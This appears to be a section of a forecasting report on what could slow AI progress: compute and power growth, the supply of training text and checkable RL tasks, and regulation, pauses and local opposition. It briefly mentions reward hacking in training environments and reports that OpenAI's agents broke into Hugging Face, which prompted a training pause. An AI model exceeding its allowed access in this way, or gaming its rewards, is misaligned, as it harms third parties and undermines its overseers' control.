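| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of text or other data) | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| Delays between one training step and the next | | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> |

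The researchers concluded that a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be possible by 2030. They expected power to be the first limit, followed by chips.

To estimate the power for such a run, they started with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,000 H100s and 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP is 5,000 times larger. They expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to halve the power needed, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 GW. Epoch AI later estimated 4 to 16 GW.

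Training compute has so far followed the study's path. Growth of four times a year from GPT-4 would put it at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in July 2025, which matches the estimate for Grok 4, released that month. Developers have published little about training compute since then. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for the largest 2026 models and projects 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> in 2028, or growth of almost four times a year.

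Construction has gone faster than the study assumed. In the spring of 2026, New Carlisle passed the low end of the study's 2030 range for a single site. TSMC's plans implied about 55,000 packaging wafers a month by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was about 70,000. The study's ranking of the limits was less accurate, since memory supply has held back chip production while the largest sites have continued to get power.

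The study's most doubtful assumption now is that a developer might put 80% of its chips into its largest run. If the true share is nearer the 15% in the OpenAI example, a developer needs more than five times as many chips in total for the same run. The researchers also examined only what was possible, not whether anyone would pay for it. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again found that the trends could continue, and named investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

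### Sudden expansions of compute

An infrastructural discontinuity is a jump in the compute available for training, well above its recent trend, that comes from hardware rather than better methods. It can happen in three main ways:

- A new chip generation arrives. If it does twice as much work per watt, a developer that replaces all its chips doubles its compute without a new grid connection.
- A developer gets a much larger cluster, by building one or by renting it. SpaceXAI, for example, built the Colossus 1 site, and Anthropic now uses it.
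- Developers stop large training runs for a time but keep installing chips. If the largest possible run grows fourfold during a one-year pause, the first run afterwards can be four times the size of the last one.

Forecasters can often learn of a new cluster before it opens. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate when each large site will open and how much power it will have.

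| Evidence | Time before the site opens | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Permits for buildings, water or air quality | Often more than a year | Planned size |
| Cleared land in satellite images | Up to about two years | Construction has really begun |
| A finished roof | About 150 days | Likely opening date |
| Cooling equipment in place | Weeks to months | Power capacity, usually to within a factor of 1.5 |

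Chip orders give less warning. Factories make the processors about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship, and package them about eight weeks before shipment.

For example, in a schedule published in June 2026, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to take the record in July with 1.1 million H100-equivalents. No other site on the list would pass it for 15 months. Then three sites would break the record in quick succession, with 2.0 million in October 2027, 3.5 million in November and 3.7 million in January 2028.

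The jump in computing power between October 2027 and January 2028 would mostly make up for a lull. Compared with the last record, computing power would more than triple in three months, which is a year of progress at the usual rate. But a trend line that doubles every seven months reaches 3.8 million just before October 2027, so the largest site would by then be about a year behind the trend. In January 2028 it would still be three or four months behind.

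A training run 3.4 times as large adds about 8 points on the ECI, by the rule of 6.5 × ln *f*. A forecaster could therefore expect slightly weaker progress from larger runs in late 2027 and a stronger period in 2028. Developers can reduce this effect by linking sites or running them for longer. Epoch AI's database covers only about 44% of the world's AI compute, and a company could still expand an existing site before October 2027. But a new gigawatt site that will be ready by then should already be visible, since it takes up to two years to build.

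Forecasters are least likely to foresee a jump that comes from reallocating existing chips. A developer can move chips from experiments or customers to one training run without any construction that would show up in permits or satellite images. In the OpenAI example, this could make the largest run almost seven times larger, which is worth about 12 points. The company could not sustain this, because its research and income would suffer.

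### How slower compute growth reaches capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a simple rule: if R&D compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(AC) and dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup>E<sup>λ</sup>.

Here *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute, *A* is the gain from better algorithms and *E* is the compute for experiments. The horizon depends on effective compute, *AC*. Experiments improve the algorithms, and *β* sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Over time, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times that of *E*. If *C* and *E* grow at the same rate, and the horizon rises as a fixed power *γ* of effective compute, then

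growth of the horizon = *γ*(1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of compute.

Slower compute growth therefore does damage twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the idea of a fixed power by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in the same family use the same algorithms and differ only in compute. On logarithmic scales, straight lines with one shared slope explained 91% of the variation within each group of results, or 95% after a correction for how the developers balanced model size and data. The evidence covers only two families, and progress seemed to level off for the largest models.

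The rule also fails to explain why horizons have grown faster since 2023, even though training compute stayed on its old trend at least until Grok 4. Something else must have changed, and reasoning training is the obvious candidate. The main version of the model assumes that compute is the only input to research, which rules out AI researchers improving algorithms without more chips.

Whitfill and colleagues found that under OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows around 2028, models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. That example is now out of date. METR's November result of about 40 hours is only two doublings short of a working month, so even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, models would reach a month by early 2028. A slowdown would still delay longer horizons and higher success rates.

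If compute growth slowed from 4x a year to 2.5x, the rate at which chip supply is growing, its logarithmic growth rate would be 66% of what it is now. If all progress slowed in proportion, the ECI would gain about 9 points a year instead of 14, and the time horizon would double every 6.5 months instead of every 4.3. If algorithms kept improving at their present pace, the ECI's growth would fall by only 6.5 × ln(4/2.5), or about 3 points a year, to 11.

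The effect would take time to appear in new models. Colossus 1 reached 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025, and xAI, which ran it at the time, released Grok 4 less than five months later. That is about the shortest possible time from installing chips to releasing a model. A cut in processor orders affects chip deliveries four months later, installation can take several more months, and training can last up to nine. The delay from orders to released models is therefore likely to be between nine months and a year and a half. Chip sales surged in 2023 and growth in the ECI sped up in 2024, which fits a delay of about a year, but reasoning models arrived at the same time and could also explain the speedup.

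Developers could hide a slowdown for longer by taking chips from experiments to keep their largest training runs on trend, but this would slow algorithmic progress later. Customers would notice a shortage sooner, through higher prices or tighter limits on use.

A forecast for the end of 2027 can therefore use the present trend as its central case. If compute growth slowed to 2.5 times a year at the start of 2028 and the slowdown took a year to affect the ECI, the index would be 3 to 5 points below the present trend at the end of 2029, or about three to four months behind.

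## Training data and feedback

Developers need training material as well as chips. Pre-training uses mostly text, while reinforcement learning uses tasks and a reliable signal of whether each attempt was good. A shortage of text would slow progress on most skills, but a shortage of feedback would mainly affect work that is hard to check.

### The stock of human text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much public text people have written and when language models would use it up. It measures text in tokens, which average about 0.8 of an English word.

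1. Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the median was 510 trillion.
2. Between 10% and 40% of this text is good enough to train on.
3. Models can learn from the same text more than once, which multiplies the useful supply by two to five.

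If 20% of the 510 trillion tokens of text are usable and repetition triples their value, the effective total is about 300 trillion tokens. This was the central estimate, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

In 2024, Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens, and datasets had been growing by about 2.4 times a year. At 2.5 times a year, datasets would grow from 15 trillion tokens to the entire stock of 300 trillion in ln 20 / ln 2.5, or about 3.3 years, reaching that limit in mid-2027. The full model gave a median date of 2028 for using up the stock, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

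The 2022 version of the same study projected that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than collections of books and papers, which raised the estimated supply of high-quality text fivefold. They also found that repeating data did little harm. The projected date moved four years later because methods improved, so a forecaster should read it as the point at which the methods of its time would run out of text.

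Growth in training data also seems to have slowed. DeepSeek trained its V4 Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder, about two years after Llama 3. Between the two models, training data grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and at that rate the 300 trillion tokens would last until late 2031. This estimate relies on only two models from different companies, and the leading American developers don't publish their totals.

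Training compute gives another estimate of the demand for text. Training uses compute most efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter, and it takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. A run of *C* FLOP therefore needs √(20*C*/6) tokens. That is 41 trillion tokens for Grok 4's 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and 258 trillion, most of the stock, for the 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP projected for 2028. Reinforcement learning now takes part of the compute and needs little new text, so the real demand should be lower.

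If the text ran out, developers could still improve their models by enlarging them without adding data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that compute could increase up to a hundredfold this way before the gains level off. If compute grew fourfold a year, that would take another 3.3 years.

### Repeated text

Training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text, according to earlier work cited in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026). After that, the benefit of repetition falls quickly under standard methods because the model begins to memorise its training data.

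In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to get more from limited data by training small models on only 200 million tokens. They penalized large weights up to 30 times more strongly than usual and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that, with unlimited compute, the usual approach would need 5.17 times as much data to match these methods. A single small model trained to imitate eight models kept most of the benefit of averaging.

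If that saving held at full scale, it would delay exhaustion by only 1.9 years (ln 5.17 / ln 2.4) at the old growth rate of 2.4 times a year. Assuming that it would hold is a long extrapolation, since Llama 3 used 75,000 times as much text.

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that updating a 1.5-billion-parameter model after smaller batches of text raised the number of useful passes over a billion tokens from 8 to 20. Regrouping the documents on each pass, along with other changes, raised it to 32. But smaller batches create a practical obstacle because they require more updates, and each update has to wait for the one before. Min estimates that training a 70-billion-parameter model this way on 10 trillion tokens could take over 20 years.

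Larger batches are faster and keep some of the benefit. Combined with the other changes, they gave about half of the total improvement. Repetition should therefore stretch the supply of text further than the 2024 estimate assumed, though probably by less than the small experiments suggest.

### Private, licensed and synthetic text

Social media and messaging services hold far more text than developers can easily use. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that adding it would bring the raw total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, and that developers would run out of text a year and a half later than they otherwise would. But much of it is private, its quality is probably lower, and competing companies control it.

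Developers buy smaller amounts of better text. DeepSeek lists both licensed and public data as pre-training sources. 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reports that AI companies are ordering used books in lots of 1,000 to a million. A million books of 100,000 words each contain about 125 billion tokens, less than 1% of Llama 3's training data. These purchases can improve quality or fill gaps in a subject, but they can't support another doubling of total training data.

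Training data is much scarcer in some languages than the worldwide total suggests. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). If the same share applies to the 510 trillion tokens, fewer than 7 trillion are in Chinese, even before filtering.

Synthetic data, which AI models write, has no such limit on quantity. In 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. A model trained repeatedly on the output of other models can pick up their errors and lose the variety of human writing, though mixing in human text reduces the damage. DeepSeek filtered automatically generated pages out of its web data, so it evidently did not consider all machine-written text useful.

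Synthetic data works best where something other than the model can reject bad examples. AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data. Expert rules can do a similar job in other fields. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026) describes a system that the data company Snorkel AI and a New York hospital built to find patients with a particular type of cancer. Specialists wrote eight rules for labelling medical records and checked the results against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The final model was 93% accurate.

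A shortage of text is a weak reason to expect slower overall progress through the end of 2029. The usefulness of both synthetic text and reinforcement learning depends on how well someone can check the model's output.

### Why reinforcement learning needs checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning compares a model's attempts at the same task, so if every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing. If a model makes eight attempts and each has a 5% chance of passing, all eight fail 66% of the time (0.95<sup>8</sup>).

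Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) explain in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* that partial credit helps training. They scored most attempts by the share of requirements met, so a program that met three of twelve scored higher than one that met two. Attempts that broke existing features scored zero. This works for programs because a computer can check each requirement separately. Partial credit is much harder to assign to a research plan.

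Developers run this training in environments, simulated workplaces that define what the model can see and do. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, with a task such as summarising revenue by region. A grader, usually another program, compares the model's result with a correct one.

Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, report these prices:

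| Item | Usual price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000 |
| One exceptionally complex programming task | Up to $20,000 |

Training a model on a reinforcement learning (RL) task can cost more than buying the task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) give the example of a task that takes 500,000 tokens per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts cost $480, and using the task in five training runs costs $2,400. They conclude that developers should pay for good tasks rather than waste compute on bad ones. Their company sells such tasks, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

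Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, enough for 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026 was about $19 billion, so leading developers can afford many more tasks. The people Barber and Denain interviewed were more worried about quality, above all reward hacking. *The Training Grounds* (leehanchung, 2026) cites a result that AI can write environments for about $4 each, but Redwood Research points out that it isn't easy to verify whether an environment is sound.

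### When the result takes months

Money helps less when outcomes take a long time to arrive. Mehta and colleagues trained their model in 108 rounds, each using attempts by the latest version. Developers can run thousands of attempts at once within a round, but they can't start the next round until they have the scores. The table shows how long 108 rounds would take if waiting for results were the only delay.

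| Time until the result is known | Example | 108 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | A program passes its tests | 18 hours |
| 1 day | A customer answers an email | 15 weeks |
| 1 month | A customer renews a subscription | 9 years |
| 1 year | A new employee works out well | 108 years |

Developers can avoid waiting to see how a plan turns out by training on a quicker substitute, such as an expert's opinion of the plan or the score from a reward model, which is trained to predict people's preferences. The result is then only as good as the substitute. They could also use records of past decisions, but these rarely show what would have happened if someone had chosen differently.

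If a model could learn as much from a few attempts as a person does, it would need far fewer rounds. Epoch AI tests for this with EBR-bench, in which models play a complex board game repeatedly. In July 2026, Epoch AI saw little evidence that the models learned from experience.

### Does skill on checkable tasks carry over?

A forecast for other kinds of work therefore depends on what else can be graded automatically and how far gains on graded tasks carry over to ungraded ones. Toner poses both questions in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*.

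There is good evidence that training a model on some checkable tasks improves its performance on others. Mehta and colleagues, who work for the data company Surge AI, trained an open-weight model on 1,700 programming tasks, and its scores rose on all six outside benchmarks they tried. On one that involves building complete software systems, with projects far longer than any in the training set, the model completed five of 20 projects, up from one. Before training, its failed attempts at adding features to existing software typically passed 86% of the required tests, so much of the gain came from finishing work it could almost do. The same group had earlier trained another model on office tasks, with no programming, and its score on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

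The training method can also affect whether gains in one skill carry over to others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 reasoning models and found that reinforcement learning on mathematics generally improved other skills, while training models to copy worked solutions often did not.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training transfers to tasks that have no single correct answer. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies received mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, and others received ordinary requests scored by a reward model. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often another language model, acting as judge, prefers the tested model's answers to a reference model's.

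| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary requests, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics produced 45% of the gain on AlpacaEval that training on ordinary requests produced, and 71% of the gain on Arena-Hard. Using 46 times as many checkable problems, drawn from many subjects, did not eliminate the difference, and the resulting model scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval. Training on ordinary requests, however, improved performance on mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did.

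The experiment shows that training transfers partially to open-ended answers, at least in small models. It also suggests that a good judge can replace a correct answer for some work. But the test measured whether a judge liked a single reply, which is still quick feedback. It has little bearing on whether a model can choose a research project that produces useful results a year later.

In early 2026, Redwood Research estimated that larger models' 50% time horizon was about 20 times as long on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas as on METR's tasks. Easy checking helps because developers can train models on such tasks, and the models can also test their own work and correct mistakes as they go. The estimate rests partly on its author's own trials, and easily checked tasks of this kind are often easy to divide into small pieces, which may explain some of the difference.

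Redwood Research also finds that judgment is improving much more slowly than the general ability to carry out tasks. This may be because judgment comes mostly from pre-training, where progress may be two to three times slower than AI progress overall. The slower improvement fits Epoch AI's finding that the recent acceleration is concentrated in mathematics and programming. However, METR's ratings of AI-designed evaluations have risen from clearly inadequate to borderline, so hard-to-check skills are still improving.

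The evidence suggests that AI capability still improves on tasks without quick feedback, but more slowly. How much more slowly is uncertain, because nobody has a long series of scores for such tasks.

### Splitting a forecast by type of feedback

A forecaster can divide the target into parts by how soon and how reliably someone can tell good work from bad. Suppose the target is a research project that an AI completes without help. The starting horizons below are invented. The first rate is METR's for models since 2023, the second is its older rate, and the third is the first slowed by a factor of 2.5, in line with Redwood Research's estimate for pre-training.

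| Part of the project | Feedback | Horizon now | Horizon needed | Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write and run the code | Automatic, in minutes | 8 hours | 8 hours | 4.3 months | None |
| Write the report | An expert's opinion, in hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 7 months | 7 months |
| Choose what to study | Results, after months | 30 minutes | 4 hours | 11 months | 33 months |

The AI can already write the code half the time, but it won't choose the topic successfully half the time for another 33 months. If the forecaster used the programming rate for every part of the project, the wait would be 13 months. Even after 33 months, the AI would often fail at one of the three parts, so it would take longer to complete the whole project reliably. If a person chose the topic, most of the delay would disappear.

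The last two rates are assumptions, and a forecaster should widen the range for those parts and revise them as evidence arrives.

| Shortage | Signs that it is slowing progress | Signs that it is easing |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Developers make many more than four passes over their data, and larger pre-training runs bring smaller gains than before | A frontier model trained mainly on repeated or synthetic text keeps up with the trend |
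| Feedback | Scores on automatically graded tests keep rising while experts' blind ratings of plans and designs stay flat | METR begins to use evaluations that AI designed, or models get better at EBR-bench's game by playing it |

Higher spending on training environments could mean either that good tasks are scarce or that developers have found more kinds of work they can grade. A forecaster can tell which by checking whether scores also rise on work the new environments don't cover.

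## Regulation, deliberate pauses and public opposition

Governments, AI companies and local communities can slow AI progress even when chips and data are plentiful. To include such a slowdown in a forecast, forecasters have to estimate how likely it is and how long it would last.

### From a political event to a delay

Six questions usually supply the numbers:

- Does the measure restrict training, the developer's internal use, release to customers, or what customers do?
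- Which developers does it cover?
- When does it start?
- How long does it last?
- How well will someone enforce it?
- How much of the work will move to places or methods that it doesn't cover?

Suppose a proposed rule would stop large training runs for six months. It has a 30% chance of passing, and half of the affected work would move elsewhere. The mean delay is 0.3 × 6 × 0.5, or 0.9 months, but a delay of that length is unlikely. The forecast should show both likely outcomes, a 70% chance of no delay and a 30% chance of a delay of about three months.

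If a milestone would have a 40% chance of arriving by the end of September without the rule, and a 50% chance by the end of December, a three-month delay lowers the December chance to 40%. With a 30% chance of that delay, the overall chance of arrival by the end of December is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 40%, or 47%. The same delay would leave the ECI record 3.5 points below trend.

Weak enforcement shortens the delay, as displaced work does. If a fifth of the remaining effect is lost because developers ignore the rule, a three-month delay falls to 2.4 months.

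The delay from a rule that covers only some developers is harder to estimate, because the frontier depends on the fastest developer still working. If the leader stops for six months and its closest rival is a month behind, the frontier is delayed by about a month. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's best public model was less than a month behind Anthropic's. A report summarised by Fudan University therefore proposes a pause only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop together and can verify that the others have stopped.

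### Training, internal use and release

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes mandatory waits before a developer uses its own new model. It distinguishes between rules that block release, rules that block internal use and rules that block further training. These three kinds of rules affect a forecast differently.

Restricting a model's release doesn't change what it can do, so it doesn't delay capability if the forecast counts unreleased systems. It does delay scores on a public index. Anthropic, for example, has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause may affect the best public ECI score in 2027 more than any change to Anthropic's training schedule.

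Limits on training can delay capability itself, but developers may get round a narrow limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies agree not to train models below a certain perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could manipulate the measure. They could also keep improving models after pre-training, for instance through reinforcement learning.

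Other limits have no fixed length. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to block training or deployment above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The length of the delay would depend on how quickly safety research advances, so a forecaster would need a second probability distribution for the pace of that research.

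### Current laws and proposals

The table gives the status of the main measures in early December 2026 and a rough judgement of their direct effect.

| Measure | Status | What it restricts | Delay to the world's best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | Documentation, plus risk management for the most capable models | Little or none |
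| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Uses such as hiring, and AI in regulated products | None, though it may slow adoption |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Little or none |
| US chip export controls | In force since 2022, with many revisions | Chips that Chinese developers can buy | Little or none |
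| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September 2026, not law | Development of the most advanced systems | Long, if Congress passed it and the government enforced it |

Transparency requirements take staff time but don't stop a company from training a model. A forecaster should treat them mainly as a source of information, and as a possible first step towards stricter rules.

Legal start dates can also slip. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that high-risk systems need. The EU then moved the first group of high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027. A forecast using the original date would have been 16 months early. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the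 EU's amendments were more cosmetic than real and mostly provided extra time.

Export controls matter much more for forecasts of Chinese models than for forecasts of the world's best models. Suppose a new control halves a Chinese developer's training compute. By the rule of 6.5 × ln *f*, this lowers its models' scores by 4.5 ECI points, equivalent to a delay of almost four months. If the developer recovers half of the lost compute by renting chips abroad, the loss shrinks to 1.9 points, or about seven weeks. While memory is scarce, chips that manufacturers can't sell to China may go to American developers instead and slightly speed up progress at the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills on chip controls.

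A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would have a far larger effect. Its sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", a definition some people might apply to current models. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

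*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. That Congress ends in early January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. If the bill had a 1% chance of becoming law and would cause a two-year delay, the mean delay would be about a week, even though the delay if it passed would be the largest on the list.

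In November, Casar called a ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (2026). This narrower ban needs a separate estimate because it might be more likely to pass but might not affect ordinary training runs.

### Permits and public investment

The same six questions apply to policies meant to speed AI up. In July 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to issue permits faster for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts. This helps only where a federal permit is causing the delay. For example, getting a permit six months sooner doesn't help a data centre that must still wait a year for its grid connection.

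Public spending can also displace private spending. In 2025 the European Commission announced plans for up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Five sites would have about 500,000 chips, equal to about 3% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide by late 2025, or somewhat more if the chips are faster than an H100. In a shortage, many of these chips would otherwise go to other buyers. Splitting them among five sites would also make them less useful for one very large training run.

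### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended). No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

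The next day, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a much smaller figure. The group's model estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Six weeks is the delay to the start of one company's training run, while two to three days is the delay to the arrival of dangerous capabilities, which may be several models away. Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the January run can use better methods and more chips than the November run could have.

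A rough calculation suggests this could recover most of the loss. At 14 ECI points a year, six weeks of progress is 1.6 points. If algorithms improve 2.7 times a year and chip supply grows 2.5 times, effective compute rises by about 25% in six weeks. That adds 1.4 points to the later run, leaving a loss of 0.2 points, or about five days of progress. The calculation doesn't use the AI Futures Project's model, but it makes the same assumption that research and chip purchases continue as before.

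That assumption may overestimate Anthropic's speed. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to work such as alignment. If this slowed Anthropic's research by 5% for a year, the company would lose 18 days of progress, several times the modelled effect of the delay.

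The effect would also be larger if the next model were the one to cross a dangerous threshold. Starting later will probably make the model better, but it can't cross the threshold until its training is finished, so the crossing might be delayed by up to six weeks unless another company crossed it first. A median delay of two to three days allows for some chance of a delay that long.

The true delay may be shorter than six weeks. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pre-training one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Nobody outside the company has the schedule needed to check this.

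A forecaster should therefore allow for a different delay depending on the question. Six weeks is reasonable for the release of Anthropic's next model. For the best model from any company, the leading developer's lead over the next one limits the delay. For capability several years away, a few days is enough.

### Why a shorter wait can cause a longer delay

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Because such a wait applies to every new model, its effects accumulate, unlike those of postponing a single run.

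Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and TED-AI, a system that can do nearly all white-collar work, by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days.

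The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both analyses rely on the same model of how much AI speeds up research, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Lifland also calls it generous to assume that the wait would apply to every small improvement. If developers could exempt minor updates, they might avoid much of the delay by releasing many small ones.

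### Public opinion and local opposition

Surveys show broad support for slower development. An AP-NORC poll from October 2026 is headlined "Most adults think AI is developing too fast". In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant AI developed more slowly.

Such survey answers should only modestly change the estimated chance that a law will pass, because respondents give up nothing by answering, whereas politicians must put the law ahead of other priorities and accept opposition from industry. Local planning decisions are different because a few hundred determined residents can influence a council.

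By March 2025, local opposition had helped to block $18 billion of US data-centre projects and delay $46 billion, according to Data Center Watch, a project that tracks these disputes. It counted another $98 billion blocked or delayed over the next three months. These totals use the announced value of each project, and opposition was not always the only cause.

Two decisions in August 2025 show how much the outcome can vary. A judge in Virginia voided the rezoning for Digital Gateway, a planned complex of up to 37 data centres, because the county had not given proper public notice. In Arizona, Tucson's city council voted unanimously against bringing Project Blue, a large development, into the city. The developer then pursued the project on the same site, which is outside the city limits, with a design that would use less water for cooling.

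Work can also move to another country. Singapore largely stopped approving new data centres in 2019, partly because of their electricity use, and began accepting applications again in 2022. During and after the pause, developers built many data centres across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor.

Even substantial opposition has a small effect on frontier AI progress if it removes only part of the compute supply. If leading developers had 10% less compute than they otherwise would, they would lose 0.7 ECI points by the same rule as before, or about 18 days of progress. If half of the blocked capacity moved elsewhere, the loss would be about nine days. Less compute for experiments could increase either figure by slowing algorithmic progress.

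A national ban on new sites would affect training more, but not immediately. Large sites take up to two years to build, so if the ban exempted those already under construction, most of its effect would come after 2028.

### Two cases from genetic engineering

In 1974, leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. After a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, researchers resumed most of this work under safety rules. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, then stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about seven months from July 1976.

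Neither pause stopped the technology for long. In 1978, researchers at the company Genentech and the City of Hope medical centre got bacteria to make human insulin. They used synthetic DNA, which fell outside the strictest rules. A rival team from Harvard had to do its experiments in a high-security laboratory in England. The rules therefore affected which method succeeded first.

Opposition to genetically modified crops lasted much longer in Europe. The EU has allowed farmers to grow very few of these crops, and in recent years only one type of maize. But adoption continued elsewhere, mostly in North and South America, and the area planted worldwide grew from about 2 million hectares in 1996 to about 190 million in 2019.

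For AI, the location of the leading developers therefore matters more than the number of countries that object. An enforced US limit on training would cover most frontier development, while the same limit in Europe alone would miss most of it. The comparison is imperfect because a seed company needs farmers and shoppers to accept its product, whereas an AI company can improve a model without ever selling it.

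### How much delay to allow for

Short voluntary pauses have already happened. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had also announced temporary changes of pace by early September, and quotes a former OpenAI employee criticizing such "ad hoc decisions to slow down". A trend fitted to models from this period already includes some of the pauses' effect, so a forecaster who also subtracts them would count them twice.

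The best available estimate for longer delays comes from a panel of forecasters at the Swift Centre, who gave a 19% chance that voluntary or compulsory slowdowns would delay TED-AI by at least a year (Oscar, *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*). Their combined forecasts give a median delay of about four months and a mean of about eight. For the mean to be that far above the median, the longest 19% of delays must average roughly two years.

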